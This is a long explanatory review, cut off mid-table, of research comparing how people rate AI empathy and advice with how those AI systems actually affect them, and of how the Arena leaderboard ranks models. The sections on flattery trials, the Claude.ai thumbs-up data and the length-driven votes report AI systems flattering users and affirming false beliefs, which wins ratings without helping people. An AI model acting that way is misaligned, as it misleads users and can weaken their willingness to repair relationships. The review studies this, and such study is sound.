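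In the first of these studies, participants waited 60 seconds for a reply that they believed either the AI or another participant was writing. Replies labelled as human scored higher, with a standardised difference of 0.34. By the formula above, a reply with the human label would outscore one with the AI label about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment as a course project with 272 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a difference of 0.47. The replication is not peer-reviewed, but it suggests that the penalty had not vanished as people got used to AI.

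These experiments can't show that people write more empathetic replies than AI systems, because an AI wrote every reply. They also don't cancel out the 0.87 from the medical studies. Subtracting 0.34 from 0.87 would leave 0.53, or about a 65% chance that the AI reply scores higher. The subtraction is only illustrative, since the 0.34 comes from recipients and the 0.87 from observers of medical advice. However, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) also found that AI replies still scored higher when readers knew who had written them. The 556 people in its four experiments were outside readers, and some of the human replies came from trained crisis responders.

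### Whether the label effect is a bias

If two people get the same message and one rates it lower because a machine wrote it, whether the lower rating is prejudice depends on the question they are answering.

Suppose a man writes that he missed his daughter's recital because of work, and the reply says that he seems more upset about having promised to come than about the recital itself. Whether that is true doesn't depend on who wrote the reply, so he is making a mistake if he rates its understanding lower just because of an AI label. But he can't tell from the words alone whether the responder cared about him. Who wrote them is relevant evidence, just as it matters whether a birthday message came from a friend or from his dentist's mailing list.

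The experiments partly support this distinction. In Zhao's replication, the label had larger effects on ratings of shared feeling and concern than on ratings of understanding, where the effect was not statistically significant. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, the AI label significantly lowered ratings of whether the author seemed to share the person's emotions, but had a weaker effect on ratings of whether the author seemed to detect them.

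Users make the same distinction. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants described a chatbot's empathy as a simulation, but they didn't dismiss it entirely. Most said human empathy differs because it involves sharing a feeling and caring about the person. "I just think it can mimic empathy," one said. That participant could give a chatbot full marks for understanding and none for concern without contradiction.

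But people don't always apply their beliefs about machines so consistently. Participants in the studies by Wenger and colleagues knew the source of each reply, yet they thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones. They may have been judging effort from the text itself.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* objects to making empathy depend on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy for a child has value even if the child doesn't believe in it, and people who distrust psychologists may miss out on therapy that would help them. People have also been too slow to credit animals with mental capacities, so they could be wrong about AI as well.

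This is a good reason not to treat a low rating as proof that an AI lacks empathy, but the rating can still accurately measure perceived empathy. Similarly, a child can be right that she doesn't feel loved even if her mother loves her.

Another problem with calling the label effect a bias is that the higher ratings in the experiments by Rubin and colleagues came from participants who had been misled. The researchers had led them to believe that a person had spent a minute thinking about their troubles. If those ratings were the unbiased standard, participants would have to be wrong about the author to judge the reply fairly.

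The right label depends on what the researchers want to know. A developer can test whether a new wording conveys more understanding by giving both versions the same label. But to learn how users will feel, the developer should tell raters truthfully whether a human or an AI wrote each reply.

### When people can choose

Most of these experiments assigned people to a source of empathy, but in ordinary life people choose whether to open a chatbot or call a friend. Wenger and colleagues let participants choose. In the first of their four studies, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and received a reply that really came from that source.

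Participants chose the human deck more often, but they rated the AI's replies higher when they chose the AI deck. The human replies in the first study came from five undergraduate research assistants, who may not have been very good at writing empathic replies. A later study used human replies that the researchers had reason to think were better, some by trained crisis responders. The last study used participants' own situations instead of imagined ones. *Do people want empathy from AI?*, the team's summary for general readers, describes the same paradox of preferring human empathy but rating AI replies higher across the series.

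The AI's higher ratings don't show that people who chose a human would have been happier with the AI. People who choose the AI may already think well of chatbots, or may choose it only when they expect it to do well. Either would raise the AI's average rating, even if everyone else would find its replies no better than a human's.

To find out, researchers have to ask people which partner they want and then sometimes give them the other. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that did this. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other regardless of their choice, told them which it was, and had them chat by text for five minutes. The analysis covers 944 people. One experiment used GPT-4o and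 the other used Claude Opus 4.6.

Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it reported more empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction, and a stronger wish to continue, than those who got a person. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI had no significant advantage except in satisfaction. The AI's advantage differed significantly between the two groups, so the result isn't just due to fewer people having chosen a human, which would make a real advantage harder to detect.

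The chatbot doesn't seem to have treated the groups differently. The researchers had a language model rate the empathy in its replies, and the ratings did not differ between users who had wanted the AI and users who hadn't. If that is right, equally empathetic replies felt different to people with different expectations. A company that surveys only people who choose its chatbot for support will therefore get better ratings than it would from people whose clinic or employer gave them no alternative.

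In these experiments, 70% and 63% of people initially chose the AI, whereas participants in Wenger's studies mostly chose humans. Shi and colleagues suggest that people worry more about a stranger's judgment when they hold a conversation than when they read a single reply. Their participants did expect a human partner to be much more judgmental than an AI. People might choose differently if the human were a close friend or a therapist, so neither study can support a general claim that people prefer AI or humans.

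The human partners weren't professionals either, but other participants given the same instruction as the AI to be supportive and empathetic. The analysis left out conversations in which either side sent fewer than three messages. This probably helped the human side by removing the least responsive partners, though the researchers say that including everybody made little difference.

### Inside the conversation and outside it

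People who talk to a chatbot don't always find it more empathetic than a person, even when it has been set up to show empathy. In *The Illusion of Empathy*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) analysed 155 text conversations about news articles, 96 with a chatbot and 59 with another person. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and were instructed to act like a highly empathetic person. When rating whether their partner had "genuine empathy", people gave humans an average of 5.42 out of seven and chatbots 4.04.

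This is the opposite of what Ayers and colleagues found, and it is tempting to conclude that chatbots impress readers but not the people who talk to them. But the two studies differ in several other ways:

- The word "genuine" invites people to rate what a chatbot is instead of how it behaved. Each of the chatbot's messages also began with "Bot:", although nobody told participants outright what they were talking to.
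- The instructions limited the chatbot to two sentences at a time, which took away the advantage of length it had on Reddit.
- Participants were discussing the news, not asking for help with a problem of their own.

The other ratings are more mixed. The gap was smaller on a question about seeing the user's point of view (2.33 for chatbots and 2.66 for humans, on a scale from 0 to 4) than on one about sharing the user's emotions (1.62 and 2.37). People felt equally close to chatbots and humans. In the experiment that also asked about the overall quality of the conversation, chatbots scored higher than humans, so their lower empathy scores didn't mean that people disliked talking to them.

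The label probably doesn't explain the whole difference in ratings. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the conversations without telling it which participants were chatbots, and it too gave the chatbots lower scores, 4.10 against 4.98 for humans. Although GPT-4o could sometimes tell them apart, identifying participants correctly 61% of the time, the humans may really have written more empathetically in this setting.

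GPT-4o's scores are weak evidence of what any particular user felt. Liu, Giorgi and colleagues write that its ratings "aligned" with users', which is true only of the averages. Across individual conversations, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and users' was .07, so its scores were almost useless for identifying the conversations that users found empathetic. A developer who relied on them would learn which group had the higher average but not which users felt misunderstood.

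Recipients in Yin's study preferred the AI's words, and those in Shi's study preferred the AI if they had chosen it, so the evidence so far doesn't show that recipients are consistently harder to please than observers. A fairer test would have the person in the conversation and several outside readers rate the same exchange, with the same questions and the same information about who was talking.

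### Newer models, spoken replies and real patients

All 15 studies in the review by Howcroft and colleagues date from 2023 or 2024, and newer models might do better. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 with comments on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The human responses were a stronger comparison than those in the study by Ayers and colleagues, because the researchers used each post's top-voted comment and another highly ranked one. The raters were people who give advice at work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counselors, and they didn't know the source of each response.

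Both models ranked above the Reddit comments overall and on warmth. GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, which was slightly lower in GPT-5. So people won't necessarily rate a newer model as warmer, and some of GPT-4o's appeal may have come from flattery. The raters identified the AI replies more readily than the human ones but still preferred the AI replies, so their preference didn't depend on mistaking them for human.

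The experiments by Shi and colleagues are a better guide to how newer models do in conversation. The second, in March and April 2026, repeated the first with Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4o, mainly to check whether the findings held for another model. The main result of the two experiments combined is still the advantage among people who had chosen the AI.

One trial in the review by Howcroft and colleagues comes closer to ordinary care. At the outpatient reception of a Chinese hospital, patients spoke their questions aloud, software turned their speech into text for a system based on GPT-3.5, and the patients heard the reply as audio. The system scored higher for empathy than reception nurses, with a standardised difference of 0.79. A human expert supervised its replies and could block unsafe ones, so the trial did not test the system working alone.

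This study had real patients, spoken replies and random assignment, which most of the other studies lacked. But the empathy ratings in the review came from laypeople and health professionals who read transcripts, so a nurse who sounded kind would have got the same score as one who sounded bored if they had used the same words.

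## Checking AI ratings against what happens to users

Most studies that compare AI with doctors stop once the raters have given their scores, so they can't show whether anyone was better off afterwards. In some newer trials, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, ask them to rate it, and separately measure an outcome, such as their symptoms a month later. They can then see whether the higher-rated version also did people more good.

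In the trials so far, flattering and friendly versions of AI systems usually got higher ratings without improving users' lives, and flattery may have done some harm. The best evidence that high ratings can accompany real benefits comes from mental health chatbots, which users liked and which also seem to have helped them.

### How to read such a trial

Suppose a developer has 2,000 people talk to a chatbot about a quarrel, randomly assigning half to a warm version and half to a blunt one. Users rate the warm version 6.0 out of 7 on average and the blunt one 5.6. A month later, 30% of the warm version's users have made up with the other person, compared with 36% of the blunt version's. Because users were assigned at random, the versions probably caused both differences, which means the higher-rated version was probably worse at helping people make up.

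With only 100 people per version, the same percentages would be much less informative. If the ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the gap of 0.4 would still be statistically significant. But the true difference in reconciliations could be anywhere from 7 percentage points in favor of the warm version to 19 in favor of the blunt one. The researchers might report that warmth improved ratings and had no effect on outcomes, when their trial was too small to detect an effect. This is a common risk, because the tone of a conversation affects ratings immediately, while outcomes also depend on everything else in a person's life.

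Many trials also rely on users to report their own outcomes, so ratings and outcomes can still rise together simply because the same people report both. This bias less easily explains results in which ratings and outcomes diverge.

### Flattery and apologies

Cheng and colleagues ran a trial of this kind, in which people discussed a real conflict in a live chat with a flattering or an unflattering chatbot. The version of their paper published in *Science* in March 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in somebody else's dilemma. The table shows how much flattery changed the average answer on a seven-point scale.

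| Effect of flattery | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, label also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Ratings and willingness to repair moved in opposite directions every time. Flattery also increased people's trust in the chatbot's competence and integrity, so asking users whether they trusted it would not have exposed the problem. Some participants wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who got unflattering replies apologized or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who got flattering ones. The letters are closer to real behavior than a score on a scale, though the researchers treated this analysis as exploratory.

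In the experiment that varied the label, participants gave lower ratings to replies they thought came from an AI, as in the previous section's label studies. But flattery changed their views of the conflict by about the same amount under either label, so people can rate AI advice lower and still be swayed by it.

### Is willingness to repair the right standard?

A drop in willingness to repair a conflict is harmful only if the person had something to put right. They plausibly did in the imagined dilemmas, where Reddit voters had sided against them, but nobody judged the real conflicts in the live chats. According to the preprint, Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous, relatively low-stakes conflicts. Few participants were therefore probably refusing to make peace with someone dangerous, but it was also often unclear whether they had something to put right.

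A stronger test would ask both people some weeks later whether they had settled the conflict and whether they were glad of how they did it. Even so, reduced willingness to repair the relationship is a reasonable warning sign. A chatbot that has heard only one side shouldn't make people in ambiguous conflicts systematically more certain they were right.

A bigger problem is that the experiments compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of what users had done, and had no neutral version. The half-point gap in the live chats could therefore mean that flattery made people less willing to apologise, that criticism made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

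*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by a team that includes two of the same researchers, did use a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This suggests that some of the earlier gap came from the criticism, though it doesn't contradict the earlier result, which was about willingness to apologise.

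In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) criticize a separate claim, that AI models affirm people more than other humans do. Most of the human answers used to support that claim came from Reddit, where users tend to be argumentative. Cheng and colleagues report that their finding held when they used judgments from paid online workers instead. The critics' own experiment also supports the claim. When AI and human advisers had similar instructions, the AI affirmed the user in 87% of conversations and the human advisers in 47%.

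### Three weeks of being agreed with

A single conversation may be too short to affect anyone's relationships. The largest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* therefore lasted three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

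People rated the flattering chatbot as more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. But by the end, the flattering chatbot's users were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other people, and they felt about equally understood by them.

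The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory. Satisfaction is also a rating, so users may have judged their friends by a higher standard even though the friends behaved as before. The researchers favor an explanation of this kind. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 in the flattering group. The size of this gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. That analysis can't prove the explanation, because the researchers didn't assign the gap at random. Still, a lower opinion of one's friends could matter even if they haven't changed.

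More specific questions might have separated flattery from useful advice. In a shorter experiment with 391 people, the flattering chatbot was rated well above the neutral one for emotional support and for making people feel good about themselves, but its lead on practical advice and new perspectives was negligible (a standardised difference of 0.07). In another, 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it more often said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often mentioned objective advice. A developer who only counted choices would have picked the flattering version without learning that its advice was rated little better.

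### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Researchers can also vary how much a chatbot acts like a friend. In Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm.

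Averaged over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but not significantly more helpful. The moderately warm version got the best ratings, and the warmest one put some people off.

After a month, the warmer versions had not improved users' emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being) or their social health (a combined measure of loneliness and social connection). The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so any average benefit or harm was probably tiny. But the participants were members of the general public, many of whom may have had little to gain, so the result doesn't rule out benefits for people who are very lonely.

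The researchers also randomly assigned people either to talk about personal and emotional matters or to debate UK policy. Comparing the topics as well as the versions gives a second check on which ratings were associated with health.

| Difference over the month | Engaging | Likeable | Helpful | Emotional health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | +7.4 | +5.4 | +0.2 (not significant) | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
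| Emotional topics minus political topics | +0.6 (not significant) | +2.1 | −4.3 | −0.06 SD |

Ratings of helpfulness matched the health results better than ratings of how engaging or likeable the chatbot was. In one comparison, helpfulness ratings and emotional health both hardly differed. In the other, helpfulness ratings were lower and emotional health was very slightly worse. Two comparisons with such small effects on health are weak evidence, and people in the three-week flattery trial found the flattering chatbot more helpful. Still, developers have good reason to ask about helpfulness and enjoyment separately.

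It is less clear whether a month of chatting did any good compared with not chatting. To test this, Kirk and colleagues used a separate group of 1,506 people who had one conversation at the start and answered the health questions a month later. People who discussed emotional topics all month ended up with about the same emotional health as this group, while those who discussed politics did slightly better. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the beginning. The comparison between warm and cold versions doesn't have this weakness.

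Frequent use is no more reliable than ratings as a sign of benefit. Users of the warmer versions were sadder when the conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship, although their health hadn't improved. Across all versions, 23% of participants grew more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show this pattern. A developer who judged versions by how many users returned, rather than by ratings, might therefore still favor one that doesn't improve users' health.

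### How ratings change with repeated use

Ratings from a first conversation can greatly overstate how much people will prefer a warm chatbot later. In the first session of the four-week trial, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Engagingness ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. If both trends had continued, the gap would have closed after a little over two more weeks, though nobody tested this.

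Novelty doesn't always wear off within a few days. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third had no personal information. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and of how close people felt to it, each rose by roughly half a point between the first day and the fifth, at about the same rate for all three versions.

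The rise can't be due to dissatisfied people leaving partway, because the analysis covers only people who finished all five days. But about 10% of those who started dropped out, and their ratings might not have risen. Everyone also talked with a chatbot about relationships, so the study can't separate the effect of getting used to it from other changes over the week.

The trials' results differ even on similar questions. In the three-week flattery trial, people felt slightly more understood by the flattering and neutral chatbots over time. In the four-week trial, scores for feeling connected and understood fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. The trials used different models, topics and question wording, any of which could explain the difference. So there is no standard correction for turning a first-day rating into a prediction for the fourth week.

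A developer can compare versions among people who have used them equally often. Suppose new users rate one version while people on their fifth day rate another, equally good one. If ratings rise as they did in the Google DeepMind study, the second version will score half a point higher.

Using a chatbot can change the people who rate it as well as their ratings. In that study, people who used the version with no personal information or the one with a memory became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but users of the survey-based version did not. Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and report that AI emotional support can shift people's preferences even when they didn't choose to receive it. A higher rating in the fourth week might therefore mean that the chatbot suits the user better, or that the user now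 expects less from other people.

### Liking advice and acting on it

People can think much better of one adviser than another without behaving any differently. Maier and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed it with an AI model, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it at all. The money was real, and the participants knew whether they were supposed to be talking to an AI or a person.

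Participants rated the AI's advice much higher than the human advice, with a standardised difference of 0.89. By the formula in the previous section, someone with an AI adviser would rate the advice higher than someone with a human adviser about 74% of the time. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

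The experiment can't exclude moderate effects. By a rough calculation from the published figures, AI advice might have reduced donations by up to £10 compared with no advice, or increased them by up to £1. There was also little reason to expect AI and human advice to have different effects, because when advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. The AI gave more facts and reasons and wrote about eight times as many words, which may be why people liked its advice more.

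There is also no correct amount to donate, so this trial tests whether ratings predict influence, not whether they predict benefit. It does show that asking people whether an adviser was manipulative is a poor way to detect flattery, because people who felt that their adviser agreed with them more tended to find the adviser less manipulative, whether it was an AI or a human.

People often act on an AI's advice about their own lives. In a randomised trial of 2,302 people, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had UK participants discuss a personal matter, such as their health, with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who did, 75% said they later followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about this two weeks afterwards, and the figure was 60% even for serious problems and high-stakes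 recommendations.

Yet the advice did not improve their well-being. People may have exaggerated how closely they followed it, and a sensible suggestion about exercise, for example, might take longer than two weeks to help. Even so, developers shouldn't treat a user's report that she took the advice as evidence that it was good, only that it had a chance to affect her life.

### Thumbs-ups outside the laboratory

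Trials usually have to pay people to talk to a chatbot, and the conversations may not be ones they would have started themselves. Sharma and colleagues instead examined feedback that users of Claude.ai gave of their own accord, in a sample of over 500,000 interactions. An AI classifier looked for three kinds of potential harm:

- The conversation might leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that neighbors are plotting against her.
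- She might hand over a moral judgment to the chatbot, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- She might let it decide or write something that ought to reflect her own values, such as a message ending the relationship.

Conversations with this potential got more thumbs-ups than average, as did those where the classifier found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs. But the share of thumbs-ups was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI wrote and then regretting it.

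The obvious explanation is that people mark a conversation down only once they realise something has gone wrong. Someone who believes there is a plot against her has no reason to complain about a chatbot that agreed. However, the low ratings for regretted actions are partly a result of the method. The classifier often recognised these actions because the user had expressed regret in the same conversation, and a user who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. People who regretted a message later and never told the chatbot would not appear in this group.

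The higher ratings for potentially harmful conversations are also difficult to interpret. The classifier sometimes made mistakes, and it looked for potential harm, so a flagged conversation may not have harmed anyone. Most users never leave feedback, and those who ask a chatbot to take their side may give higher ratings than those who ask it to fix code. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, so the topic alone doesn't explain it, but the kind of person or request still could.

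Most importantly, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They might have liked it even better. The experiments on flattery did make that comparison, and people preferred the flattering replies, which makes the less innocent reading of the Claude data more plausible. (A related test in the paper found that a preference model neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged potentially harmful replies.)

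### When people like a chatbot and also improve

Users can rate a chatbot highly and also benefit from it. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot trained to provide therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more among people who used Therabot than among those on a waiting list. Users also rated their working alliance with the chatbot about as highly as clients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

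In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an app called Flourish on 486 students at three American colleges. Its chatbot asks how users are feeling and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. Over six weeks, students with the app had better scores for positive feelings, loneliness, belonging and resilience than students on a waiting list. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. The students used the app about three and a half days a week, more than the two days the researchers had asked for, and many wrote favorable comments.

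The benefits were modest. By the sixth week, the standardised difference in positive feelings was 0.33, which means that a student with the app would report more of them than a student without it about 59% of the time. The researchers tested a dozen outcomes, and after a strict correction for testing that many, none of the differences in change over time would be statistically significant. But several related measures improved together, which is less likely to happen by chance if the app did nothing. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it.

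In the students' written comments, 58% described an improvement in their general well-being. Cachia and colleagues cite this as support for their results, but the comments, like the fond memories of the men in the Cambridge-Somerville study, can't show how people would have fared without the help. Loneliness also fell among students who didn't have the app, as one might expect during an autumn term, so the app can't account for all of the change.

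Neither trial can show that ratings identify the better chatbot, because people on a waiting list have nothing to rate and so there is no second set of ratings for comparison. A blunter version of Therabot that users liked less might have reduced symptoms by more or by less. The trials do show that approval isn't a sign of harm. Their results may differ from those for flattery because both chatbots encourage people to do something that already has evidence behind it, whereas a flattering chatbot changes only how people feel about what they have done.

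### Practical help and the time it saves

Practical help should be easier to judge than empathy, because there is often a right answer or a finished piece of work. In a trial described by the Oxford Internet Institute, nearly 1,300 people tried to identify the likely medical condition in a written scenario and decide what to do. Researchers can score such decisions without asking anyone how helpful the AI was. Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead medical practitioner, warns that chatbots can give patients a wrong diagnosis or fail to recognise when they need urgent help. Patients may not realise that a clear, friendly answer is wrong, and so may have no reason to rate it lower.

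Even experts can misjudge whether AI has helped them with their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had saved them 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with it.

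Suppose a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it. A developer who believes AI saved 20% must think the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. She can time the 119 minutes, so her mistake is in estimating how long the task would have taken without AI. Waiting for an AI to write code may also feel easier than writing it, and people may confuse less effort with less time. If so, she could reasonably rate the tool highly for making her day more pleasant, but her manager shouldn't use that rating to plan a deadline.

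The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who already knew their projects very well. In February 2026, METR reported early results from a follow-up with newer tools, which suggested that AI was now saving time. METR estimated a time saving of about 18% for developers who had taken part before and 4% for new recruits, but neither result was statistically significant. METR also warned that its method had become less reliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some stayed out of the study and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. This probably made the tools look less useful than they were. Developers who say that AI speeds them up may therefore be right now, but the 2025 trial is still good evidence that they can believe this when it isn't true.

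## Ranking AI models by user preference

People who want to know which AI model is best often consult a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. The best known is Arena (first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a free website that university researchers launched in 2023. AI companies widely cite its rankings. Arena has also become a business, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its paid evaluation service earns revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

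Arena is a reasonable guide to which model's answers its visitors prefer, but a weaker guide to which model is more accurate. It was not designed to measure which model benefits people more.

### From votes to scores

A visitor to Arena types any prompt. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. She can continue the conversation before she picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both answers as bad. The site names the models only after she votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which uses Arena votes to study users' rising standards, points out that hiding the names stops people from judging a model by its reputation.

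A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, set out the mathematics. On the scale that the leaderboard uses,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

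where *d* is A's score minus B's. If A leads by 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 64%. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or 91% of votes. A lead of 10 points means only 51.4%, which few users would notice.

A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose X wins 640 of 1,000 votes against Y, and Y wins 640 of 1,000 against Z. X then scores 100 points more than Y and 200 more than Z, so the formula predicts that X would beat Z 76% of the time, even if no one has compared them directly. Voters therefore don't have to compare every pair, but the method assumes that models differ only in overall strength. If Z is good at what X does badly, X may win less often than predicted.

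The scores are also uncertain. If X wins 640 of 1,000 votes against Y, its true lead could be from about 78 to 123 points, and Arena lists models with as few as 1,000 votes. Arena now shows a range of possible ranks next to each score. For example, a model with a confidence interval of 1,486 to 1,498 could be first or second, but not third, if the model above it has an interval of 1,495 to 1,505 and the model below it has one of 1,476 to 1,484.

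Bradley-Terry scores only measure how models compare with each other. Adding 100 points to every model's score would change none of the predictions, so the scores can't show whether the answers are good. In its analysis of Arena data, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out "both are bad" votes, the only votes that express dissatisfaction with both answers. If users became harder to please by the same amount for every model, the rankings would stay the same.

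### What one score averages over

A single score combines votes from people who want different things. For example, half the voters might want help with code and the other half might want comfort.

| Voters | Prefer model X | Prefer model Y | X's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 who want code | 400 | 100 | +241 |
| 500 who want comfort | 100 | 400 | −241 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The leaderboard would show a tie, although nobody in either group should be indifferent between the models. The result also depends on who votes. If 700 of the voters wanted code and 300 wanted comfort, X would win 62% of the votes and lead by 85 points, even though neither the models nor anyone's preferences had changed.

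Real differences between tasks can be even larger. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons about programming games in Python but only 53% of those about movie recommendations. (A language model judged these comparisons, and 30 prompts is a small sample, but luck can't explain a gap that wide.)

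The mix of voters and prompts on Arena is unlikely to match any particular reader's needs. In early 2024, 77% of its conversations were in English and conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes followed a single question and answer. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. The mix also changes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since May 2026 the site has counted votes from ordinary chats that it converts into comparisons, and these chats contain longer and harder prompts and more coding.

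Separate leaderboards for different tasks solve part of the problem. In November 2025, Arena added eight for occupational fields, such as medicine and law, and one for the 5.5% of prompts that it classed as expert-level. But one programmer may still want a short fix while another wants an explanation. The data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* don't identify the voters, so an analyst can't separate one person's preferences from another's or tell how many people voted.

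### How length and formatting affect votes

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, asked why GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low, when many people's experience suggested otherwise. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that style partly explained the rankings, because users tended to vote for longer answers and, to a lesser extent, for answers with more headings, bold type and lists.

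A model that writes long answers and wins often may simply be better, so comparing models' average lengths would prove little. But the same model's answers vary in length from one prompt to the next. If X beats Y more often when X's answer is the longer one, something connected with length is affecting the votes. LMSYS estimated this effect by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b* + *γz*)).

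Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models, *z* is the difference in style between their answers, and *γ* is the weight of that difference in the votes. For length, *z* is A's length minus B's, divided by their sum. A 20-word difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 words (0.02). This method, called style control, estimates the strengths and weights together and ranks the models by strength alone.

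Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. LMSYS rescaled the features so their weights would be comparable. If it used standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes when the two models were equally strong. That equals about 43 rating points, compared with 5 for lists. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers contain more lists and users were partly rewarding the length.

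Some models moved a long way in the overall ranking.

| Model | No style control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
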